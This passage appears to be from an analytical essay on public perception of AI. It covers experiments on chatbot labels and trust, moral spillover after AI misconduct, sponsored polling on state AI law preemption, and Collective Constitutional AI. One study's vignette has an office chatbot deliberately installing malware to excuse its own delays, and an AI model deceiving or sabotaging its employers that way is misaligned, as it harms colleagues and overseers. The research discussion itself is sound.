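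Pew finished its latest survey on June 28, shortly before the break-in, so it will have a baseline the next time it asks about concern and excitement. If it also asked people which AI they had in mind, it could begin to tell whether their opinions or their picture of AI had changed.

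## Do descriptions and single incidents change how users judge AI?

Experiments can separate the effect of a single incident from that of other news, which polls taken after the Hugging Face break-in cannot do. Much of the early research varied what people heard about a system before they used it.

### Toddlers, executives and caring machines

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 140 Americans planned a trip with a travel chatbot. The replies were really typed by a trained person who didn't know what each participant had read about the bot. Some participants read that it was modelled after a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", both of which suggest competence. Others read that it was modelled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and a control group got no description.

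| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Competent description | Incompetent description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability, after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 3.42 | 4.25 |

Khadpe and colleagues see this as contrast, with users judging the bot against its description. But people who expected competence still rated the bot higher on average after using it than before, though their ratings rose by only 0.48 points, compared with 1.61 among people who expected less competence. The bot could exceed everyone's expectations because a person was doing its job. If a bad chatbot had been described as a toddler, users might have found it as incompetent as the description suggested.

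A second study with about 20 people per description suggests that much of the benefit came from the "toddler" description. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 for "toddler" and between 3.35 and 3.55 for "young student", "recent graduate" and "trained professional". No other pair of descriptions differed significantly. When 80 other people read a description without using the bot, their interest in trying it averaged 2.95 if it was described as competent and 1.50 if it was described as incompetent. Surveys of potential customers and of users could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which description works better.

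Two of the four descriptions, the toddler and the trained professional, also suggested warmth. People talking to these bots spent about four minutes longer on the task and had longer conversations (101 words against 82). The kinds of words they used did not differ significantly between descriptions.

Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, tested descriptions of a chatbot's motives. They told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot cared about them, would try to manipulate them, or had no motives. Everyone then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. For half of them it ran on GPT-3, an early large language model, and for the others it was a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring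 believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative.

| What people heard about the chatbot | Trustworthiness of GPT-3 (1 to 7) | Trustworthiness of ELIZA (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 |
| It is caring | 5.13 | 1.83 |

The description significantly affected trust in GPT-3 (p = .0005) but not in ELIZA (p = .78). People who had been told that GPT-3 was caring also rated its mental health advice higher (4.52, against about 3.6 in the other two groups).

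MIT News also reports a feedback loop in which people who thought GPT-3 was caring wrote more positively, which made its replies more positive too. The supplementary data support only part of this. Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both sides of the conversation became more negative over time, though the correlations were weak (−.11 to −.18). Among people who thought it was caring, the users' messages showed no significant trend, and GPT-3's became slightly more positive on one of two measures. The analysis grouped people by what they believed after the conversation, not by what the researchers had told them, so an unpleasant conversation could have led people to think GPT-3 was manipulative.

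### Help from an AI that wasn't there

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient that may still make patients feel better because they expect it to. In an AI placebo study, researchers tell people that AI is helping them when it isn't. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes online experiments with word puzzles. People who had read that an AI was adapting the puzzles to them thought they had performed better, but their error rates didn't change significantly.

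In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) also tried describing the imaginary AI as harmful. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Half read that the AI improved performance and reduced stress, and half read that it worsened performance and increased stress. Everyone did the task once with the AI supposedly on and once with it off.

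Participants estimated that they got about 142 of 200 letters (71%) right with the AI on and 130 (65%) with it off. They actually got 90.1% right with it on and 89.4% with it off, and were 7 milliseconds faster with it on. The placebo effect on behaviour was real but tiny compared with the effect of practice, which made participants 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

Kloft and colleagues conclude that people expect AI to help even when they have read that it will hurt. That seems right, but their evidence that the description made no difference is weaker. Only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed there was an AI. All eight items on the evaluation form, and all three standard scores for usability and user experience, were lower after the negative description, although only one item differed significantly. The usability score, which runs from 0 to 100, averaged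 64.6 after the negative description and 67.7 after the positive one, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 points lower to 4 points higher. In an online follow-up, 90 people all read the negative description, and those who had to pass a test on it expected less overall benefit than those who didn't (4.6 against 5.1, where 4 is neutral), so some of the optimism may have come from people who hadn't read the description properly.

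### Newer tests of labels

Studies from 2026 suggest that an AI label can still raise expectations, but that using the product may cancel this out. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected more from a computer mouse with an AI label, but after using it they neither rated it higher nor performed better with it. The label may have lost its influence so quickly because nearly everyone knows how a mouse should feel.

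Labels can matter more for advice, which people often can't check. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared several names for a source of advice on predicting stock prices and judging romantic attraction. In a first study, 115 people said which source they would prefer. In a second, 568 people each saw one name and one task, and the researchers measured how far the advice moved their answers:

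$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}.$$

People preferred an adviser called an "algorithm" to one called a "chatbot" and followed its advice more, whether the task was about shares or romance. The weight people give advice is how far they move toward it, so someone who first guesses a share price of 100, hears 120 and settles on 105 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. These results go beyond the vignette experiments by Langer and colleagues, in which people only rated an imagined system. "Chatbot" may bring to mind a program that chats and makes things up, and "algorithm" one that calculates. If so, the name affects judgment partly by giving people an example to judge by.

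An AI agent's apparent character can also affect what people do. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* reports an experiment with a trust game, in which players decide how much to entrust to a partner. People trusted AI agents less when the agents seemed cold.

### What one assistant's misconduct does to the rest

In the scandal experiment, thinking of a few disgraced politicians lowered trust in politicians in general. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether the same effect, which they call moral spillover, occurs with AI.

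In the first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble as a result. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing happened. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, how likely it was to act morally, and how much moral concern it deserved. They also gave these ratings for its group, either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants.

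The second study, with 684 people, used the same story with three changes. The assistant was named Ezal, the groups were now "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general", and everyone rated both groups, whichever kind of assistant they had read about.

The table gives the average rating of the assistant's own group on a scale from 1 to 7, first among people who read the neutral story and then among those who read about the wrongdoing.

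| Group | Would act immorally | Would act morally | Deserves moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: chatbot assistants | 2.74, 3.93 | 4.63, 4.08 | 3.82, 3.45 |
| Study 1: human assistants | 2.67, 3.49 | 5.05, 4.40 | 5.89, 5.53 |
| Study 2: AIs in general | 2.51, 3.61 | 4.95, 4.73 | 4.28, 3.65 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05, 4.15 | 4.44, 4.50 | 6.59, 6.34 |

(The article's text has the 4.63 and 5.05 in Study 1 the other way round, but only this order fits its overall averages and its statistical tests. The 4.73 in Study 2 doesn't fit the overall average for AIs either, which implies a figure nearer 4.5.)

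In Study 1, the wrongdoing explained 13% of the variation in views of the group's immorality, 6% in views of its morality and 2% in moral concern for it, setting aside variation explained by other factors. Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference in these effects between chatbots and human assistants. The difference for immorality was close to significant, with ratings rising 1.19 points for chatbots and 0.82 for human assistants (p = .07).

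In Study 2, people thought worse of AIs in general after reading about Ezal the AI, but hardly changed their view of humans after reading about Ezal the human. Expected immorality rose by about 0.8 standard deviations for AIs and 0.1 for humans, calculated from the published standard errors. The effect differed significantly between AIs and humans on all three measures, and this difference explained about 4% of the variation in immorality and morality and 1% in moral concern.

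The claim that nothing spilled over to humans is well supported for immorality but less so for moral concern, where the rating of humans fell from 6.59 to 6.34. Manoli and colleagues report this drop as non-significant (p = .47), but it is more than three times the standard error implied by their figures.

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as all alike, in the way that outsiders to any group tend to see its members, whereas everyone knows how much humans vary. The set-size principle offers a slightly different explanation. On that principle, one new example rated $x$ moves the average $m$ of $n$ existing ones by $(x-m)/(n+1)$. People rated Ezal the AI 5.17 for immorality, so a rise from 2.51 to 3.61 implies

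$$n = \frac{5.17 - 2.51}{3.61 - 2.51} - 1 \approx 1.4.$$

The same calculation for humans gives about 14. Both numbers are rough, especially the second, which depends on a change of 0.1 points that could be zero. But people did respond as if they knew one or two AIs and many humans. If so, spillover should shrink as people get to know more kinds of AI, though it may not shrink much if they see all AIs as alike.

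Because three things changed between the studies, it isn't clear which one stopped the spillover to humans. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading an invented story, so the effect may not last.

### When a government algorithm fails

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied errors rather than wrongdoing, in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. One experiment used a real news story from Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the participants read the true version, and half read that a person had made the decision. They rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make an error. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. A nationally representative sample and a sample of people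 in technology gave similar differences with other stories.

Longoni and colleagues also think the reason is that algorithms seem alike, and they tested this more directly. In one experiment, some people read that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the predicted chance of error for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a person, although the text nearly gave away the answer. In another experiment, knowledge of AI made no difference, but people expected fewer errors from an algorithm if a person would make the final decision.

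The effect could matter outside the laboratory. People read about a failure by either an algorithm or a human, then said how likely they would be to apply for disability benefits, family assistance or consumer protection that relied on another algorithm or another human, respectively. Those who had read about the algorithm said they would be less likely to apply.

In the experiments on benefits and consumer complaints, however, everyone read about a failure. People expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but some may have expected more from algorithms before they read the story. The experiment on different contractors makes general distrust of algorithms an unlikely explanation for the whole difference, but a group that read no story would have shown how much of it the story caused.

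### Do rivals gain?

The inclusion/exclusion model predicts that when one company's chatbot misbehaves, a specific rival will look better by comparison. No published experiment appears to have tested this with competing AI systems.

The closest evidence suggests the opposite. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" study in which people used several algorithms for different predictions. When one performed badly, they became less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms. But those algorithms were presumably unfamiliar, and Bless and Schwarz expected people to judge unfamiliar rivals more harshly.

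A recall of one brand's cars can hurt or help sales of other brands. American Marketing Association (2017) describes research by Tellis and colleagues on online talk about recalls of Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler cars. A 1% increase in complaints about one model line cost a rival about $3.8 million a month in sales, and the damage was most likely when the two brands came from the same country or the recalled brand dominated the market. Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) found that a major recall raised sales of brands that buyers could switch to, though those brands had also spent 25% more on advertising their prices. Sales are a poor measure of contrast, because someone who needs a car and no longer wants a Toyota has to buy another brand, even if her opinion of the other brands hasn't improved.

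An experiment on AI would need a group that reads about no incident. Participants would rate a famous rival, an unknown rival and AI in general in random order, because the order of the ratings in the scandal experiment reversed the effect on trust in politicians in general.

### What is in a trust score

Companies and researchers often ask users to rate a system's usability or trustworthiness and treat the average as a property of the system. The experiment with GPT-3 and ELIZA shows what else is in it. Write the average rating of system $s$ after description $d$ as

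$$y_{sd} = \mu + \alpha_s + \beta_d + \gamma_{sd},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_s$ is the system's contribution, $\beta_d$ is the description's, and $\gamma_{sd}$ is whatever depends on the particular combination.

The system affected ratings more than its description did. Averaged over the three descriptions, people rated GPT-3 2.6 points more trustworthy than ELIZA on a seven-point scale. But ratings of GPT-3 itself differed by 1.3 points depending on whether people were told it was caring or manipulative. A difference that large could easily decide which of two similar products looks better.

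Researchers can't correct for a description by subtracting a fixed amount, because its effect depends on the system being described ($\gamma_{sd}$). GPT-3's lead over ELIZA was 3.3 points when people heard that the chatbot was caring, 2.7 when they heard that it had no motives and 1.8 when they heard that it was manipulative. Giving every user the same description makes a comparison fair, but the size of the difference still depends on which description they hear. ELIZA was probably so poor that nothing could make people trust it. A description can sway people more when a system's quality is hard to judge.

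This may also explain when using an AI weakens the effect of its description. In Khadpe and colleagues' travel experiment, the warm descriptions made people expect the bot to be 0.8 points warmer, but after a short conversation the gap was 0.1 and no longer significant. Kloft and colleagues' participants expected the imaginary AI to make them faster, rating it 62 on a scale where 50 means no difference, and afterwards rated it 55. People can notice how polite a bot is or how fast they are. But the description of GPT-3's motives still affected trust after half an hour, perhaps because people can't tell from a conversation whether a chatbot's kindness is a trick.

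Few studies have followed users for longer than half an hour. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* reports that 52 people found AI much more empathetic after five days of friendly chats than after keeping a journal (68 against 52 on the study's scale), while their trust in it was about the same. This shows that use can change one judgment without changing another, but it does not show whether use erases the effect of an earlier description. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites evidence that people revise their expectations of multi-purpose AI systems cautiously, so their first experiences influence them most. A description that affects which task someone tries first could therefore have a lasting influence even after they have forgotten it.

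Experience can mislead people too. In laboratory experiments described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people read too much into an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard. A user who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may stop trusting it with questions about tax law, even though it might answer them well.

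## What can polls tell lawmakers about AI?

In November 2025, a member of Congress could have found conflicting polls on whether Americans would let the federal government override state AI laws. In one poll, 71% preferred a single national policy, while in another, 57% opposed blocking the states.

Lawyers call this kind of override preemption. The Senate had defeated an attempt at it in July by a vote of 99 to 1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In the autumn, Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual military spending bill, but that failed too. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025).

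### Four polls from one month

TechNet, an association of technology executives, commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters, and TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) has the full questionnaire. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has warned publicly against preemption, used YouGov. The results appear in its *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, and Institute for Family Studies (2026) gives the sample as 1,000. A progressive advocacy group surveyed 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). YouGov also asked 14,928 adults a short question of its own on November 26, in *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025).

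| Sponsor | What people had to judge | "Not sure" offered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | No | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies | Congress using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | Yes | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% not sure |
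| Demand Progress | Whether states should be allowed to "make their own laws regulating artificial intelligence", after mention of a bill to prevent it | Yes | 35% not allowed, 52% allowed, 12% not sure |
| None (YouGov's own question) | "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | Yes | 34% support, 36% oppose, 30% not sure |

(YouGov's chart gives five shares: 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%. The last row reads them in the order of answers that YouGov printed when it repeated the question in spring 2026, from strong support to strong opposition and then "not sure".)

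TechNet's wording makes a national policy sound more orderly than state laws. "50 individual states mandating" suggests fifty different sets of rules, and "development policy" suggests helping an industry grow. Respondents had also just said how worried they were about China winning the AI race, and whether they thought a national standard would keep American companies competitive.

The word "block" in the Institute for Family Studies question makes clear that states would lose a power they have. The mention of a military spending bill probably mattered little, though it may suggest that somebody is trying to slip the measure through. In June, the institute had asked about legislation to block states from regulating AI for ten years, with no mention of the military, and found 55% opposed and 18% in favour (Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1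 Margin* (2025)).

Demand Progress asked its question after five others. In one of those, 78% said large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. After that question, respondents could easily have seen a bill restricting the states as a favour to those companies.

None of the four questions named a state law. The Institute for Family Studies' June article mentions some, including laws against pornographic deepfakes and a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users. Someone who pictured these laws would probably have answered differently from someone who pictured a start-up filling in fifty forms.

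YouGov's own question is the hardest to explain. It also uses "blocking", and the same company ran the Institute for Family Studies poll, yet it found a near tie. One difference is that the institute surveyed voters and YouGov surveyed all adults. To see whether that could be enough, suppose that 60% of adults voted in 2024 and that those voters answered as they did for the institute. Support among everyone else would then have to be

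$$\frac{34 - 0.6 \times 19}{0.4} \approx 56\%,$$

and by the same sum, opposition would have to be under 5%. It is hard to believe that non-voters are that keen on preemption. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the mention of Congress, perhaps earlier questions in the institute's survey. Some people may also have taken "the federal government" and "regulating AI" as a sign that the question was about whether Washington should regulate AI.

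### Preferring one policy without banning the others

The most useful comparison is Morning Consult's own survey of 1,800 registered voters, conducted on December 17–19 for the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the question mentioned Trump's executive order, then offered two views. One was that states should be able to pass AI laws to "address local needs and concerns", and the other was that they should be prohibited from doing so to spare companies "a patchwork of regulations". The first view got 57%, the second got 24%, and 18% of voters weren't sure.

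One company, surveying the same kind of people less than a month apart, found 71% agreeing with a client that wanted a national policy and 57% agreeing with a client that wanted state laws. TechNet's poll had no "not sure" option, but that explains only part of the difference. If every undecided person in the December poll had chosen prohibition, support for it would have reached 42%, still 29 points below TechNet's figure.

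The two results are compatible because the questions ask for different judgments. A voter can prefer a single national policy to fifty state policies and still think a state should be free to act if Congress does nothing or too little.

Other results suggest that many Americans think this way. When Demand Progress described the choice more fully, 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, and 34% wanted a single standard that they couldn't. Only 1,529 people answered this question, which came after several about Republicans and Democrats fighting over the bill. Even in TechNet's survey, 70% agreed with a statement that national standards would be crucial but "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". That statement combines two claims and invites agreement, so the 70% is probably too high. Even so, the result makes it harder to cite the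 survey as support for overriding state laws.

TechNet's question also leaves out how strict the single policy would be. A voter who wants every new model tested before release could choose that policy, and so could a voter who wants almost no rules. A member of Congress who has to vote on a strict or a lenient bill can't tell from the answers whether these voters would support it.

### Twelve questions and four points

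TechNet asked its main question twice. In between, each respondent answered twelve other questions, nearly all of which gave reasons to want a national policy. For example, TechNet asked how worried people were that a "fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to beat China, and whether fifty changing sets of laws would hurt small companies. One question included a sentence arguing the other side, that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead.

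TechNet then told respondents that people sometimes change their minds during a survey, and asked what they preferred "after learning more". This time 75% chose the national policy and 25% the states. Unlike TechNet, organisers of deliberative polls give people arguments from several sides, although "learning more" makes the two exercises sound alike. TechNet's press release, *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans* (2025), leads with the 75% and omits the 71%.

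In this case the more biased figure is only 4 points higher. Among respondents who chose a side, 71% chose the national side in TechNet's first question, and 30% (24 out of 81) chose prohibition in the Tech Oversight Project's survey. That 41-point gap is about ten times the shift that followed TechNet's twelve questions, which suggests that the options offered affected answers much more than the arguments did.

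This inference is uncertain for several reasons. The 4 points come from the same people answering twice, while the 41 points come from different people, a different month and a question that named the executive order. Trump's signature may have turned some Democrats against preemption. TechNet's first question also came after the ones about China and competitiveness, so the 71% may already include part of the effect of TechNet's arguments. People who have just given an answer may also repeat it to seem consistent, even when a pollster tells them they can change their minds.

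An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would randomly give people either TechNet's choice or the Tech Oversight Project's, and either the twelve questions or none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual threshold for significance, each of the two groups compared needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

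people. For 71% against 75%, that is about 1,900 people per group, or 3,800 in all. For 71% against 30%, about 20 per group would do. TechNet's survey, with nearly 2,000 people, was therefore big enough to test the larger effect many times over.

### Who pays for the question

Groups outside the technology industry also commission slanted questions. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,016 voters whether they would support a law making "Big Tech, not taxpayers" cover the full cost of data centres. The question opened with statements that data centres raise energy bills, pollute and create few jobs. There was no "not sure" option, and 85% were in favour, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025).

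A dispute from 2026 shows how much critics can establish about a sponsored survey. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) is a set of slides by a polling firm that works for Democrats. Its message is that Americans see AI as one more advantage for a wealthy elite and want government protection. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, attacked the slides in *Polling as Propaganda*. ITIF also has an interest, since it argues for faster adoption of technology and its supporters include large technology companies.

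ITIF's best objection is to a Blue Rose question about the government's priorities. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. The first got 58%, the second 20%, and 22% weren't sure. ITIF calls this a false choice, because technology that raises productivity can benefit workers too. Blue Rose did state a drawback for each option, which many polls on regulation don't do. But the drawbacks were hardly equal, since one was lower profits for technology companies and the other was lost jobs.

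The charge that Blue Rose primed people with talk of a rigged economy is weaker. The slides use that language, but nothing in them indicates that respondents saw it before the AI questions. The 64% who called America rigged did so in a December survey that offered "mostly fair" as the alternative. The AI results come from January and March.

ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying an even split, with 44% optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. But both results are on the same slide, and the opening summary uses neither. ITIF doesn't mention a third result on that slide, in which 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. Either side could have picked a result it liked, because asking about "society as a whole" instead of "future development" turned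 a 3-point lead for optimism into a 21-point deficit, though the answer options probably differed too.

ITIF's criticism of the last slide is stronger. The slide contains the script of a political advertisement, including the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says this claim has no credible basis. Blue Rose tested in experiments how much such videos raise support for Democrats. The experiments may well be sound, but they measure what persuades people, and false claims can be persuasive.

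One finding from Blue Rose, a partisan firm, can be checked against an outside poll. Blue Rose found that 57% of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported by Scripps News, 64% said it was developing too fast. A partisan firm can evidently get a result similar to that of a news organisation's pollster.

Summaries and citations tend to simplify sponsored poll results. In Blue Rose's survey, 58% said that helping workers was the more important of two priorities, but *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, a policy paper from Economic Security Project, reports that they agreed it should be the government's "top priority". In TechNet's poll, 68% agreed that states may lack the knowledge to spot vulnerabilities and should not set "national security standards" for AI. TechNet's summary drops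 the word "national", which turns a fairly obvious statement about defence into a broad one about safety.

Sponsors can reasonably reply that nobody else would have paid to ask about a particular provision in the week it mattered. They also often publish their questionnaires, which makes these criticisms possible. Academic researchers aren't always so open. Of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not disclose who funded them.

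### Should lawmakers listen to surveys at all?

Tahaei and colleagues' main objection would apply even to a survey with no sponsor. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks ways of involving the public in decisions. Surveys are on the fourth of eight rungs, called consultation, where people can give their opinions but have no assurance that anyone will act on them. Respondents don't choose the questions or interpret the results, and they usually don't see the results either. The main question in TechNet's survey, for example, gave voters no way to say they wanted national rules with room for state laws.

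They also warn of an "illusion of representation". Fourteen of the 44 papers claimed a representative sample, but a sample can match the national census and still misrepresent a minority. In a British example they cite, one survey found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, with no such discrepancy for the majority population. A poll on preemption could be just as unreliable about a small group's opinions, which, unlike smoking rates, can't be checked against facts.

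Tahaei and colleagues say they don't want to discourage surveys altogether. They would like researchers to let the people a survey is about help choose its topics, and to combine surveys with other methods.

The democratic case for polls is that they let lawmakers hear from people who can't easily lobby. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, note that soon after the executive order, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, sent Congress a proposal for federal rules. A parent worried about chatbots can't easily do the same. If lawmakers ignored polls, lobbyists would have even more influence over what Congress believes the public will accept.

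Polls can inform lawmakers, but lobbyists commission them too. In June 2026, the Tech Oversight Project published surveys from the districts of two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who were working on a preemption bill. *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed efforts to weaken existing laws on catastrophic risk. "Weaken" is the campaigners' description of the bill, and few people favour weakening protection from catastrophes. The lawmakers' staff can learn what constituents think from these surveys only if they read the questions as well as the percentages.

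### What a lawmaker can still use

Results are most credible when sponsors with opposing aims get them using different wordings. Three groups opposed to preemption found more people against it than for it, but their polls might all have been biased in the same direction. The lack of majority support is more credible because YouGov also found it with its own question, which showed 34% in favour of blocking the states in November and 31% the following spring. No poll here found majority support for barring states from making AI laws when the question stated that effect. It is less certain that a majority opposes it, because opposition ranged from 36% to 57%.

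TechNet is also right that people want a national policy. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, and 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% weren't sure. Of those who chose, 78% picked the federal government, slightly more than in TechNet's survey. Demand Progress, on the other side of the debate, found that 86% wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards. When pollsters don't force a choice, many people want both levels of government involved. In a Fox News poll described by Balara (2026), 51% of voters said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, and 39% said the same of state governments.

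Taken together, but not individually, the headline figures suggest that a lawmaker drafting a bill could expect support for national rules, but opposition if the bill also stops states from adding their own.

Comparisons within one survey are also useful because the sponsor, sample and date are the same for every answer. Demand Progress asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too much or not enough, then asked the same question about business in general.

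| More worried that the government will regulate | Too much | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all respondents | 21% | 68% |
| Business, all respondents | 45% | 44% |
| AI, Republicans | 24% | 62% |
| Business, Republicans | 61% | 25% |

Earlier questions about technology companies may have inflated the 68%. But the effect would have to be very large to overturn the finding that many Republicans who distrust regulation in general make an exception for AI.

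Even these comparisons can mislead when one question describes a more vivid case than another. In Blue Rose's March survey, 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year. When the question said the job would be lost because of AI, 56% were concerned, even though AI is only one of the ways to lose a job. The answers aren't strictly contradictory, because being concerned about something isn't the same as thinking it likely, but naming a cause seems to have made the loss easier to picture.

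Experiments deal with this problem by comparing randomly assigned groups. Toscano and Stone, whose report the Institute for Family Studies published, told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, such as support for limiting state regulation, and asked whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, a less convenient result for the institute than its 3-to-1 headlines. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about changing their votes "with a grain of salt", which seems right, but random assignment still lets researchers compare how voters react to different positions.

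TechNet's questionnaire contains a small experiment. About half of the respondents judged a statement that "individual states" should have no power to decide how companies develop AI products elsewhere in the country. The other half judged the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". Based on the published counts, 17% of the first group disagreed, compared with 23% of the second, and a difference of that size would rarely arise by chance. Naming two states seems to have made some people more willing to let states have that power, perhaps because they live in one of the two or admire its government. The word "large" could also have mattered. TechNet left the comparison out of its press release.

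## Can survey answers and ratings serve as alignment targets?

An alignment target is whatever developers try to make an AI system follow, such as a set of values, rules or preferences. Developers sometimes include people's opinions in this target. They can ask the public for principles and train a model to follow them, or ask people to rate a model's responses and train it to produce the kind that people rate highly. A context effect in the training data then becomes part of how the model behaves, whereas a lawmaker can discount a doubtful poll.

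### Rules from a thousand Americans

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a training method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and train the model to favour responses that fit them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had members of the public write a constitution.

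The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family could take part. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements, and had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number per submitted statement. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything hateful or off topic, which left 275 statements.

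The voting software, Polis, found two groups of people who tended to vote alike. For each statement $s$, the organisers then multiplied together the estimated shares of each group that agreed:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This score, called group-aware consensus, rewards statements that both groups like. If 86% of each group agrees, the score is $0.86^2 = 0.74$. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.475, even though most participants overall may support the statement. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final version had 75 principles.

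About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. None of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

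### What the seed statements did

Nine of the 21 seed statements are still recognisable in the final constitution. That is no better than the average statement did, since the cut-off was only slightly above the median score. All eight seeds that the organisers had labelled potentially controversial dropped out, including one on protecting free speech and one on putting marginalised communities first. (The final text does have a principle about conspiracy theories, the subject of another of the eight, but in different words.)

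The seed statements evidently influenced what people wrote, since participants in pilot tests without them were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference because mainly the first few voters saw them, but those voters' own statements then served as examples for everyone who came later. Participants also had ideas that no seed contained, such as making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The organisers could have measured how much of the constitution depended on the seeds by giving different seeds to two randomly chosen halves of the sample.

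The examples that voters had in mind may have mattered more. One principle was that the model should choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the public's model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who agreed that AI shouldn't be scary may well have been picturing a menacing robot, and might have been happy for a chatbot to tell ghost stories. Voting on principles can't reveal this kind of misunderstanding. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour next time, which would make the principles clearer, but someone would have to choose the examples.

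### OpenAI's sample conversations

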